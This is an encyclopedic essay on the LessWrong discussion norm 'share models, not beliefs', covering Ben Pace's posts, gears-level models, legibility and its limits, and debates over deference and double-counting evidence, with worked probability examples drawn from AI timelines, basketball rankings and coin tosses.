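# "Share models, not beliefs" as a norm of discussion on LessWrong

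## What the norm says and where it comes from

"Share models, not beliefs" is a norm of discussion on LessWrong, a web forum founded in 2009 for people who want to reason and decide better. People who follow the norm give the reasoning behind their conclusions, such as a probability or a date, along with the conclusions themselves, so that others can check the reasoning and combine it with what they already know. A *model* here is a person's account of which factors drive an outcome and how they connect, from which predictions follow. A *belief* is a conclusion without the reasoning.

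The phrase is the title of a series of posts that Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, published in 2018. The series includes *A Sketch of Good Communication*, from the end of March, and a follow-up, *Form Your Own Opinions*, from 28 April. The March post opens with a remark that Oliver Habryka made at a 2016 workshop on building models. Habryka liked comparing rough estimates with other people, but found it far more interesting to hear which variables and models they had used.

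### The argument from AI timelines

Pace was writing for people who worry that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. They often asked one another for an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Usually they asked by what year the other person thought human-level AI was 50% likely, and then they tended to argue over the number. One person would complain that the other had not changed their forecast enough after AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. The other would answer that some respected person thought human-level AI was 30 years away.

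Pace thought they were discussing the wrong thing. Each date has a causal story behind it, and the stories differ in kind. One person may have a view on whether the brain uses something like backpropagation, the procedure that trains artificial neural networks, and therefore on whether current techniques already contain the key insights. Another may estimate how hard intelligence is to build by reasoning from monkey brains, human brains and evolution. A third may count resources, such as the number of new machine learning PhDs each year and the computing hardware available to each of them.

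Two people might both answer 2045 for different reasons. The first thinks that machine learning has all the ideas it needs and lacks only hardware. The second thinks that an essential idea is missing and that a handful of brilliant researchers will need about that long to find it. The first would study the safety of existing systems. The second would consider much of that work wasted, because they expect the dangerous systems to run on principles nobody has discovered yet. They agree on the date but disagree about nearly everything that affects what to do. Pace calls agreement that people reach before they understand each other "false consensus". He does allow that if two very different models agree in many places, that is evidence that both have captured something real. A single shared date should not count as such evidence when the two people favor different strategies and expect different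 outcomes.

Exchanging models can also move two people with different estimates outside the range they started with. Pace imagines a speaker who expected human-level AI later than their partner did, because the speaker was thinking only of a growing number of average researchers. The partner points out that the very best researchers sometimes make large jumps, which everyone else can then build on. The speaker adds this to their own model and arrives at an earlier date than the partner's, which they could not have reached by averaging the two estimates.

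Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk had already worked through such a case in a post with a title similar to Pace's, *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James both start out 20% confident that a coin is biased, and both know that a biased coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times. Jane gets five heads and concludes that the coin is 65% likely to be biased. James gets four heads and a tail and concludes 39%. Jane's tosses are about 7.6 times as likely to come from a biased coin as from a fair one (0.75⁵ divided by 0.5⁵), and James's about 2.5 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives about 19, which turns starting odds of 1 to 4 into 19 to 4, or 83%, far above the 52% they would get by averaging their beliefs.

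James's tosses were evidence *for* bias, even though his 39% sounds like doubt. A listener who knows the starting odds and the rules of the game can work backwards from the 39% to what he saw. In an argument about AI timelines, nobody knows the other person's starting odds or the rules, so people have to explain their reasoning. Salamon and Rayhawk caution that the multiplication is valid only if the two sets of evidence are independent. If Jane and James had watched the same five tosses, multiplying would have given them unjustified confidence.

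### Agreeing with the expert

In the outcome Pace calls the worst, a person hears an expert say 0.6 and adopts that number without changing their own model, which gives a different probability. From outside, this looks like a success. Pace thinks people do this especially with experts and high-status people, partly to look as if they know what they are talking about.

Someone who replaces their own estimate with the expert's 0.6 loses sight of the gap between the two. That gap is informative, because either the expert knows something they have missed or the expert has made a mistake. Keeping both estimates in view would let them notice their confusion and investigate it. Instead, they carry on with a model that may be faulty and a number that nothing in the model supports.

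Pace's second post raises the objection that the expert is probably closer to the truth, so if you could import Einstein's insights about physics into your mind, you should. Pace answers that memorised words produce no feedback. If the learner has one of them slightly wrong, it won't clash with anything else the learner knows. On Pace's account, having an opinion means having a causal model that makes predictions and connects with one's models of other things.

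One of Pace's invented examples is deliberately crude. Someone recalls that evolution took 10⁹ years to get from the first complex cells to human brains, guesses that human developers are 10⁶ times as efficient, and so expects human-level AI 1,000 years after the first computers, in 2956. When the forecast fails, they can learn something definite about either evolution or developers, whereas someone who had memorised an expert's date would learn only that the expert was wrong.

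These are good reasons to keep one's own model, but they don't settle which number to act on, and the expert's 0.6 may well be the better choice. Pace accepts that a logistics team in a hurry should go straight to a joint decision. The natural way to keep one's own model and still act on the better estimate is to hold two numbers at once. The vocabulary for this predates Pace's posts by ten years.

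### Impressions and beliefs

*Models vs beliefs*, a LessWrong post by a basketball fan, gives an example from the sport. Ben Taylor, host of the podcast Thinking Basketball, ranked Draymond Green's best years as the 22nd best "peak" of the century. The fan's *model* is an account of what makes a player good, including shot creation, finishing, defence and various statistics, and it puts Green at about 45th. This lower ranking is the fan's *independent impression*, meaning what a person would conclude from the evidence and arguments alone, giving no weight to the fact that others hold a view.

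If a million dollars depended on the right answer, though, the fan would say 22nd, because Taylor knows far more about basketball. This is the fan's *all-things-considered belief*, the conclusion a person reaches after also giving weight to what others believe. Moving from 45th to 22nd is *deference*, which means adopting or moving towards someone's view because of who holds it. If the fan tells a friend "Green is 22nd" without explaining further, the friend has received a *belief* in the sense of Pace's slogan. The friend cannot tell that the number is Taylor's or that the fan's own analysis gave 45th, and may count two people as supporting the ranking when only one does.

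A person can change their mind after listening to an expert without deferring to them. In the comments, the fan describes a toy version of the model in which Green scores 15 out of 100 for shooting and 90 for passing, and shooting counts double. Green's overall score is therefore 40, which ranks him perhaps 500th. Suppose Taylor then argues that defence matters and that passing deserves more weight. The fan revises the model, and Green's score rises to 75, which moves him up to 325th. The fan understands the arguments behind this whole change and could repeat them to someone else. Moving Green further up, to 22nd, only because the fan trusts Taylor would be deference.

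Another commenter suspected that the fan and Taylor didn't disagree about Green and were ranking players by different criteria. The fan doubted this, since both of them care about roughly how much a player improves a team's chance of a championship. Nobody could settle the question from the numbers 22 and 45 alone, but it might take five minutes if both sides wrote down their weights.

The distinction between impressions and beliefs goes back to Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong grew. A commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factored in the opinions of others. Hal Finney responded on 12 April with a post, *Naming beliefs* (Finney 2008), asking readers for a name. He thought such opinions were arguably more useful to hear about, even for "majoritarians", who defer to majority opinion. That makes sense, because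 a majority is poor evidence if its members have merely followed one another. According to *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name that people eventually adopted. Few people used it until about 2017, when posts by Katja Grace revived the idea. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis made an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

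The line between independent impressions and deference is blurrier than the definitions suggest. In 2009 Salamon and Rayhawk proposed that people separate impressions based on evidence they had verified themselves from the rest of their beliefs. According to the EA Forum entry, the economist Robin Hanson liked the proposal but asked where a fact recently looked up in an encyclopedia would belong. The basketball fan's supposedly independent ranking of 45th raises the same problem, because their model includes award voting and general reputation and so partly defers to other people's opinions.

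### Models with gears

Some models are much more useful to a listener than others. LessWrong writers call a model *gears-level* when its parts constrain one another so tightly that someone who forgot one part could work it out from the rest. The idea comes from Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017). Valentine worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

The main example is an opaque box with a gear showing at each end. If someone turns the left gear counterclockwise, an observer can't tell which way the right one will turn. Taking off the lid lets the observer see a row of meshed gears, each turning the opposite way to its neighbours, and trace the motion from one end to the other. Valentine offers three tests of how gears-like a model is.

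1. If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can one infer? With the lid on, the direction of the right gear reveals at most whether the number of gears is odd or even. With the lid off, a surprise leaves only a few explanations. Perhaps the second gear sits on a vertical track and slides upwards instead of turning.
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one variable is different? With the lid on, it is perfectly easy to imagine the right gear going the other way. With the lid off, one gear cannot reverse while it stays meshed with neighbours that turn as before.
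3. Could someone who forgot the value of one variable derive it again? With the lid on, no. With the lid off, they need only count along the row.

The Alignment Forum's *Gears level* entry points out that the tests are rules of thumb and do not fully define the property. They do show what people can do with a model that they can't do with a report. Suppose Joe looks into the closed box and says that the right gear will turn clockwise. His report is evidence, and it gets stronger as more people look and agree with him. Then someone removes the lid, and an observer sees gears that imply the right one will turn counterclockwise. Either the observer has misread the gears or Joe is wrong, along with everyone who agreed with him, however many they are. The observer can also ask Joe specific questions, such as whether he thinks one of the gears is on a track or whether he miscounted.

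Valentine makes a point similar to Pace's complaint about agreeing with experts, using the example of a pupil who adds 25 and 18 and carries the 1 because the teacher said so. The pupil gets the right answer but would be stuck after forgetting the instruction, while a pupil who knew that the 1 stands for a ten could work it out again.

Valentine warns that having gears does not make a model good, because the parts of a false model can also fit together well. Most useful models also have few gears. For example, Valentine's sense of whether a particular book would please their mother has few, but it is still worth using. Valentine had felt some pressure among LessWrong-style rationalists not to talk about models that lack gears, but disliked it and thought it was more important to notice where the gears are missing.

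John Wentworth later proposed a sharper criterion in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019), under which a gears-level model makes falsifiable predictions about the *inside* of a system, separate from its outward behaviour. Wentworth imagines a contest to predict how a wheel on one side of a gearbox turns when someone cranks the other side. With hundreds of thousands of data points, the winning algorithm predicts the wheel very well, but it cannot distinguish a box with three gears from a box with five, because the two behave identically. Opening the box could refute a gears-level model even if the model predicted all of the behaviour correctly.

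A listener can check a model with gears more easily than a bare correlation, because each part of the model is a separate claim and the listener may already know something about one of them. The only way to check a correlation is to collect more data of the same kind and see whether the pattern holds. The advantage is large for AI timelines. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 until then, but anyone who hears that it depends on the yearly number of machine-learning PhDs can look that number up today.

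Wentworth's example of a correlation that failed is the Phillips curve. In almost a century of economic data, unemployment was low when inflation was high, which seemed to show that governments could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanent inflation. Central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high for years. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown from models of how people behave once they expect prices to rise. Someone who knew only the curve had no reason to doubt it, but Friedman's model would have let them ask whether people really do adjust their expectations in that way. Wentworth concedes that gearless models predict very well where data are plentiful and the system stays the same, so the case for gears is strongest for events that are rare or new.

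### Reception

LessWrong's members rated Pace's first post well. In the site's *2018 Review*, 59 of 430 eligible voters assessed 75 posts from that year, and *A Sketch of Good Communication* came 11th among those not about AI. The median post drew 17 votes, and the organisers trusted the rankings only to within about ten places. One reviewer said Pace's post described what LessWrong would ideally be about. Another reported feeling constant pressure to agree with whoever was in the room, and warned that if two people plan something together without comparing models, each may act in ways the other never expected, and one may feel betrayed.

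The post opens *Epistemology*, the first volume of *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a printed set of LessWrong essays published in 2020. The computer scientist William Gasarch reviewed the set for outsiders in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022). He found that most of the essays in *Epistemology* were about how to have a good argument, and he did not discuss Pace's. He liked many of the ideas but wished that more of the authors had given examples.

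People on LessWrong still link to *A Sketch of Good Communication*. Commenters linked to it twice in April 2025, and the announcement for the Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group's meeting on 20 January 2026 also included a link.

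## How to share a model, step by step

*A Sketch of Good Communication* divides an exchange of models into three steps. Two people start with different models, they talk until each understands how the other sees the world, and then each works out a new probability. Pace's follow-up post puts another step in front, which is to have a view of one's own. Neither post has much advice on what to say during the talking. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger who checks the claims in nonfiction books, has a good deal. Together they give this procedure:

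1. Each person forms a view before hearing the other's.
2. Each states the factors in their model, the links between them, the evidence for each, and what would change their mind.
3. The listener restates the model until its owner accepts the restatement.
4. Each works the other's model into their own and derives a new estimate.

### Forming a view first

Pace finds that once people have heard someone else's view, they have great trouble imagining that the world could be different, especially if the other person is likely to be right. Someone who has no view yet should therefore ask for a few minutes of silence before hearing the other person's prediction, and use the time to list the variables they think matter and make their own prediction. Otherwise they may never find out what they would have concluded independently.

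The view can come from a non-expert. Pace made up three people with AI timelines while admitting to knowing very little about economic growth or large software projects. One is the forecaster who reasons from the speed of evolution and arrives at 2956. Another has noticed that coding projects take 50% longer than expected even once the theory is settled. This person takes the date by which there should be enough hardware to build a human brain, estimates how long the coding will take, and multiplies that estimate by 1.5. The third asks how much of the workforce AI would have to automate for the economy to double at a given speed, and when current trends would reach that level of automation.

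All three have connected their views on AI to their views on something else. If someone convinces the software developer that their date is wrong, the developer also learns how long projects take and will plan their own work differently. The economist would learn either that GDP is a worse guide than they thought or that they had extrapolated the trend badly. This is Pace's main reason for integrating an expert's model instead of memorising it. Connecting models provides feedback that memorised words lack, and it lets people use data from one model in another, which helps most in subjects where data are scarce.

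Jacob Lagerros, who was organising a paper-reading session with Pace, was less sure. He wanted a detailed, structured read-through, and said that when the AlphaGo paper came out, sometimes people just needed to learn how AlphaGo worked. Pace thought people should recall their existing models, notice what confused them and make predictions before reading, especially when a paper was important, because evidence about the big questions is rare. Pace concluded that the truth was somewhere in between. People can spend a minute in silence before a conversation and still learn the details afterwards.

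### Laying out the reasoning

Suppose the software developer expects the hardware in 2030 and thinks the coding looks like a ten-year job. If they say only "2045", they share a belief. To share the model, they would explain that they added 1.5 times the coding estimate to the hardware date. They would also say that the 1.5 comes from their own projects, all much smaller than this one, and that they would change their mind if records showed that very large projects run even later. A listener who has seen big projects take three times as long as planned can then replace 1.5 with 3 and get 2060, without disputing the hardware date.

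Van Nostrand calls this quality *legibility*, meaning how easily others can see and check the reasoning behind a claim. She advises people to replace "probably" and "a lot" with numbers, even if the range is very wide, because she has seen long arguments end suddenly when both sides did so. They should also say where each belief comes from, even if the source is "gut feeling" or "someone I trust told me." Finally, they should make clear whether an example is evidence or an illustration. If the speaker would keep their view even if the example turned out to be false, it is an illustration, and the listener doesn't need to refute it.

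A legible claim can still be wrong. Van Nostrand thinks *Mindset*, by the psychologist Carol Dweck, is legible but wrong, and she can easily say where she disagrees because Dweck reported exactly what the experimenters told the children. They told some children that they must be smart at the problems and others that they must have worked hard. A critic could therefore object that a difference of a few words was far too slight to have such large effects.

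She had more trouble with *Against the Grain*, James C. Scott's history of the earliest states, although Scott labels his sources carefully. She tried to check his date for the first walled, territorial state and quickly found a walled city 3,000 years older. She couldn't tell whether this contradicted him, because he doesn't define a state until about halfway through the book. Arguments about AI timelines can fail in the same way if one person uses "human-level AI" to mean a system that can do any desk job and the other means one that can also build a house.

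Writing legibly takes time and tends to make prose dry, and demanding precision can make people abandon ideas they have only half worked out. LessWrong users nevertheless valued her essay *Epistemic Legibility*. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, RobertM (2023) listed it eighth by votes among the 339 posts users had nominated.

### Restating the model

Pace likes to spend an hour or two exchanging models before either person tries to change the other's mind. People who skip this step risk the false consensus that Pace complains about.

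Feeling that you understand a model is a poor guide to when to stop discussing it. Van Nostrand describes people who think they have grasped an argument, excitedly repeat it to their friends, and then can't answer the most obvious questions. Restating the model to the person who shared it raises those questions while that person is still there to answer them. The restatement has to include the links and the evidence, because people can repeat a conclusion like "you think 2045" without understanding the reasoning behind it.

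Having the listener restate the point also catches words that the two people use differently. Van Nostrand once heard a friend use "common knowledge" in its technical sense, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The friend listening took it to mean widely held knowledge. Van Nostrand stepped in, and she thinks the conversation would otherwise have been useless at best. If the listener had tried to put the point in their own words, the two would probably have found the problem without her.

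### Combining the models

Suppose a building project will succeed only if it gets a permit and raises enough money. Ann knows only about the permit, which she thinks is 60% likely, so she gives the project a 60% chance. Bob knows only about the money and gives the project 70%. If they average their beliefs, they get 65%.

If they explain their models instead, each learns about a hurdle they had missed. The project has to clear both, so its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is lower than either of them thought.

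This calculation assumes that nothing else can stop the project and that the hurdles are independent. If investors would be more willing to invest once the permit had arrived, Ann and Bob would need the chance of raising the money *given* a permit. If that were 85%, the project's chance would be 0.6 × 0.85 = 51%. The calculation also assumes that each person's number covers only their own hurdle. Ann might really think the permit is 80% likely and have lowered her number to 60% to allow for problems she hadn't heard of. If the money was the only such problem, multiplying 60% by 70% would count it twice, and the right answer would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. Bob would discover this when he restated her model and she corrected him.

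Ann doesn't have to accept Bob's 70% estimate that investors will pay. If she thinks the chance is only 50%, her estimate for the project falls to 30%. If she thinks Bob is too pessimistic and the chance is 90%, she gets 54%. Even if she were certain of the money, she would get only 60%, so the average of 65% is too high by her reckoning. Ann and Bob may still disagree, but now they know that they disagree about the investors, and they can ask some.

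### Knowledge that its owner cannot put into words

Unlike Ann, who can name the permit, many people who are good at something can't name what their judgement depends on. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made this point in *Limits to Legibility* (2022) as a "gentle pushback" against Van Nostrand's essay and similar ideas, including Pace's.

Kulveit asks what would happen if someone demanded transparent reasoning from AlphaGo, a Go program with two main parts. One is a tree search, which works through possible continuations of the game. AlphaGo could show this part of its reasoning as a sequence of board positions. The other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is. AlphaGo could not explain this part, which is the most important, because the estimate depends on a huge number of past games and nobody can trace it back to particular ones. Kulveit thinks human mastery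 often consists of something like the network.

One commenter objected that the full search tree is also far too big for anyone to read. The reply was that a tree can be pruned to a few readable lines of play, while a list of the network's arithmetic stays unreadable. But Kulveit points out that AlphaGo could prune the tree to a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's evaluation. These might convince a human player, who would still have only a superficial idea of why the program rated the move highly.

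He thinks people do this too. One process in the mind reaches a conclusion and another produces justifications for it. If a friend refutes the justification, the person's conclusion often doesn't change, because it never depended on that argument. A strong norm of legibility encourages people to produce more such arguments. It may also make them worse at what they do, just as a Go grandmaster would play much worse if he chose only the moves he could best justify.

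Kulveit's example is a conversation about whether to teach someone Getting Things Done, a system for organising tasks. An adviser feels that it won't do this person any good but can't say why, which isn't very helpful. Pressed for reasons, the adviser might recall a Twitter thread about motivational techniques whose results failed to replicate, and another about very organised people being less creative. The questioner says that those studies are weak, and the adviser gives in, dropping a hunch that may have been good even though the studies had nothing to do with it.

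In the version Kulveit prefers, the adviser admits they can't explain the hunch but says where it comes from. They have met about a hundred people on courses who were trying to have a positive impact on the world, and similar feelings have proved right more than half the time.

Kulveit had already made the argument about AlphaGo in a comment on Pace's original post. Pace first replied that the knowledge people find hard to express is often the most important, so they should work hardest at making it explicit. He later conceded that this missed the point, because the brain may turn many experiences into a single feeling and then discard the experiences, so that even the person with the feeling no longer has the evidence. Pace borrowed an example of a libertarian and a communitarian Christian who disagree about how to organise society. One has repeatedly suffered from trusting other people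 and the other has repeatedly seen it work out, but neither may be able to say so.

According to Kulveit, some of the main disagreements about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, are of this kind. His example is Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked on the subject for more than a decade. Attempts to explain why they disagree often end at a difference in "taste", which affects how much weight each gives to an argument. A newcomer is like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position, except that the newcomer can't ask them to play it out.

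In a later self-review under *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit ranked the idea among perhaps the five most important for aspiring rationalists to understand. He suggested that their most common mistake may be replacing good intuitive judgements with arguments they can state, and that effective altruists go wrong when they replace caring with verbal moral reasoning. The review is very short and gives no examples of either, so these claims rest mostly on Kulveit's own experience.

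### Sharing cases and track records

Someone who can't explain an intuition can still share the cases that formed it, such as the adviser's hundred people, and report how often it has been right.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that cases can convey knowledge without words. The researchers searched the network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself chess, for patterns behind its plans. They kept those that another AI program could learn from and that contained something absent from human games. Then they showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each pattern, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board, but AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side. The researchers didn't try to put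 the ideas into words, so the grandmasters had to spot them themselves. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

That is encouraging, but four people is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The grandmasters also had enormous experience, and a beginner might have seen nothing in the same positions. The researchers could search AlphaZero's network for the most instructive examples, while Kulveit's adviser can only draw on their memory of a hundred people.

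A commenter on Kulveit's post thought that the adviser could do better by imagining what would happen if the person tried the system. The person might become anxious, keep it up for two weeks and stop, or find that it worked too well and burn out. The questioner can compare these predictions with what they know about the person, even if the adviser can't say where the predictions came from.

The adviser's track record of being right "more than half the time" is informative only if we know how often the system fails for everyone. If 60% of people give it up, an adviser whose warnings come true 60% of the time has shown no special insight. The adviser may also not know about all of their mistakes, because people who took the advice never tried the system.

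Christiano and Yudkowsky have tried to establish a record of predictions against each other. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the disagreement they found after a long exchange in November 2021. Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the very powerful AI they were arguing about arrived.

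*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 systems from the two companies each solved all but the last and hardest of the six problems, scoring exactly enough for gold. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of "epistemic credit". This means someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had assigned twice the probability to what happened. Christiano later added that a smaller change would also be reasonable, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

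After almost four years, the bet lets a newcomer who wants to know whose taste to trust on alignment update by a factor of two at most, based on a question about school mathematics. Christiano's estimate had already doubled in 2021, from 4% to 8%, when he looked through past IMO papers and saw how often four correct solutions were enough for gold, which anyone can check. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

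People can also abuse permission to cite intuition. One commenter worried about people who cite their track record when their reasoning is unclear, then insist that only the argument matters when someone questions the record. Another, ofer, replied to Kulveit that if an unconscious desire for status or power may be influencing someone's decisions about a high-stakes project, others should press that person hard for justifications. This seems right to the extent that the listener can check the answers. But Kulveit's adviser has nothing to gain, so a rough account of where the hunch came from is probably more useful than two studies from Twitter.

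### Signs of a failed exchange

Stock answers are the easiest sign to notice. Pace warns against being a "button-wall", which gives the same response whenever someone presses the same button, and suggests asking whether one is repeating old explanations or giving detailed ones for the first time. An expert who has heard a question many times may well have a good stock answer. Giving the same answer to a follow-up question that it doesn't fit is more worrying.

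If the owner rejects a restatement, the listener should try again, and a few failures are normal. But if the owner rejects every version and can't say what is wrong with it, they may be changing their position. Van Nostrand treats it as a warning sign when nobody can pin down what a person believes, or when the person's answers to different objections contradict each other. Alternatively, the owner may have an intuition of the kind Kulveit describes, in which case the pair should stop restating it and discuss cases instead.

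Reasons that people invent after the fact are the hardest to catch, because they make the exchange look successful. The listener can ask whether the speaker would change their mind if a particular reason turned out to be false. If not, the belief does not depend much on that reason, and the listener should ask what else it rests on. When Van Nostrand had no source for a belief in a blog post, she used to search for one and link to the first article that agreed with her, even though discrediting the article would not have changed her mind. She now thinks it more honest to write that she believes the claim but only vaguely remembers why.

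## When to pass on a conclusion, and how to label a borrowed one

Exchanging models can take an hour or two, and nobody can do that for every question. A shopper who wants to know whether infrared thermometers are about as accurate as oral ones can look up what a large hospital says, without learning how either kind works. Pace's logistics team has no time to compare models. So people who follow the norm still have to decide when a borrowed conclusion is good enough, and how to pass one on without misleading anybody.

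### The case for deference

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is still 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only how reliable they are has no reason to favour either, so the outsider should say 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, averaging their estimates would produce smaller errors than leaning towards Adam or Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own reliability as the outsider does, so they should say 60% too.

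Lewis argues that Adam does better by setting aside what he knows about leaves because his 80% already summarises his reasons. If he shifts the average back towards his own view because the leaves look so convincing, he counts the leaves twice.

The benefit grows with the size of the group. If ten people make independent guesses, the expected error of their average is about a third of one person's. When the others are real experts, the right weight for one's own view may be close to zero, just as someone with an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time from a sundial. Lewis points to a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would destroy jobs. A student who has just learnt why it must may think the argument settles the matter, but the economists all know that argument, so they probably also know something the student doesn't.

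People often reply that they have noticed something the experts missed. Lewis suggests showing it to the experts and seeing whether it changes their minds. He asks those who dismiss a whole field as biased, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may be as ideological as a professional and know less economics.

Averaging works much worse before people have shared their reasons. In a footnote, Lewis repeats Finney's example of two people who each see a different one of two coins land heads. Each puts the chance that both coins are heads at 50%, so their average is also 50%. But the right answer is 100%, because either of them would have said 0% after seeing tails. Ann and Bob made a similar mistake when they averaged their estimates for the building project. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest when people still disagree after sharing their models, as Adam and Beatrice do.

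Lewis also concedes that it can be hard to identify the experts. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. An outsider needed some idea of how such a bomb might work to know that the physicists were the people to ask. Lewis considers a compromise in which people work out for themselves which factors matter and how they connect, but defer to experts on how much weight each deserves. Someone who did this could share both their own model and the weights they borrowed from experts.

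### When deference goes wrong

Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, accepts that for most questions we can find someone who would judge better than we do if they knew what we know. He thinks deferring is correct to the extent that we want an accurate answer most of all and will make the effort to find that person. It makes most sense for beginners in an established subject, such as a branch of chemistry, who should provisionally accept what they hear while staying curious about why it is true. It also makes sense for people who don't hope to master a topic, when a good answer is worth the effort of finding out whom to trust. Cotton-Barratt deliberately leaves out fields with no agreed way of measuring progress, where he is less sure what to advise.

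Deferring can go badly if someone chooses the wrong expert, but also if they choose the right one and the two can't tell each other enough. Aditi may have better judgement than Sarah and still give her worse advice than Sarah would give herself, because Sarah can't explain the whole situation to her. In the extreme case, Sarah never speaks to Aditi, but reads an article and does what she imagines Aditi would recommend. Deferring can also slow down learning, since people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models fail. And people who forget why they believe something may go on deferring long after they know enough to judge for themselves.

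Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone's knowledge from deferring to their authority. An employee who follows a boss's plan may be doing only the second. People who confuse the two can come to sincerely believe what was only a working assumption. He recommends telling the boss, "I'm doing X because you told me to", and adding that Y looks better. The boss may be happy with that, or may realise that the employee needs to understand why X is good to do it well.

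The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch worries more about people who never form a view. He once tested dietary supplements on himself, repeatedly narrowing down which ones helped, and concluded that a mixture of B vitamins had the strongest effect. Friends told him it might be a placebo effect. Critch replied that he hadn't known what any of the supplements were supposed to do, so he had no reason to expect more from one than another. That is a good answer to the placebo objection, although the result could still have been due to chance. Critch came to think that his friends were really objecting to anyone doing science alone.

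He considers this attitude especially harmful in new fields such as existential risk research, where there are essentially no experts and someone has to start working things out. Groups also need members who think independently. Critch cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that when each voter is right more often than not, a majority vote in a large group is very likely to be right, but only if the voters are sufficiently independent.

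Lewis accepts much of this. He grants that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything, a point he credits mainly to Pace. But he disagrees with Critch about what people in a new field should believe in the meantime. Lewis was working on catastrophic biological risks, a field he thought had hardly any established experts, and he still looked to experts in neighbouring fields. When he had no equals to consult, he asked whether a crowd of reasonable people would agree with him if they studied the question. A researcher can follow both Critch and Lewis by doing the work and then doubting the result.

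### What to pass on

A bare conclusion is enough for the thermometer shopper. The question has a settled answer, the shopper has no plans to study thermometers, and a mistake would do little harm. Someone choosing a research project based on an AI timeline needs the model behind it, because people who predict the same date may recommend opposite projects. The logistics team needs a decision first, but its members can say which parts of the plan they doubt and explain why afterwards.

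Whether to defer also depends on who will copy the answer. Emrik, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, proposes that people making high-stakes decisions should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions, but that experts whom others rely on should be reluctant to adjust their views towards one another's, because a survey of experts is worth more if each has judged the evidence separately. Emrik thinks deferring is fairly harmless for people nobody else defers to.

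It is often best to report both numbers. The basketball fan in *Models vs beliefs* can say, "My model ranks Green about 45th, but I'd bet on Taylor's ranking of 22nd." A friend can then act on Taylor's ranking, count it only once, and ask what the fan's model leaves out. One commenter compares using such a model to estimating A + B + C + D + E after working out only A + B + C. Blindly trusting an expert may give a better total, but the partial sum shows which terms are missing.

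People who do this track their impression and their all-things-considered belief separately, say which one they are giving, and base their decisions on the all-things-considered belief. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more useful to announce, because listeners can combine it with other people's. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on monetary policy but says that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

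### Counting one source twice

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Two friends who started at the same odds have read the same report, and its evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each friend says 75%. If the listener thinks they reached this independently, she will multiply the two ratios, get odds of 9 to 1 and become 90% confident. If she knows they read the same report, she will count its evidence once and reach 75%. With ten friends, the same mistake would produce odds of 59,049 to 1.

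Combining two friends' estimates is harder when their sources only partly overlap. Suppose the second friend has also seen something else that favours the claim 2 to 1, and so puts the odds at 6 to 1, or 86%. That is the right answer, but someone who multiplies both friends' odds gets 18 to 1, or 95%. The second friend can prevent this by separating what they read from what they saw for themselves. Tsvi (2025) recommends this in *Tools for deferring gracefully*, and also suggests what people can say when they have nothing of their own to add. They can say that they haven't studied the question but trust Carol on it, and that anyone who wants to persuade them otherwise should debate Carol.

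People who average opinions can make the same kind of mistake. In an example of Lewis's, Adam gives a claim 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie would each give it 40% on their own judgment. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved halfway towards Adam and announces 60%, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times.

This can spoil the wisdom of crowds, on which Lewis partly relies. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, with each guess a mixture of what the person saw and the crowd's average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right weight, because deferring gives early observations extra weight in the average. If the second person gives equal weight to the first guess and their own observation, the first person's observation makes up three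 quarters of the average of the two guesses.

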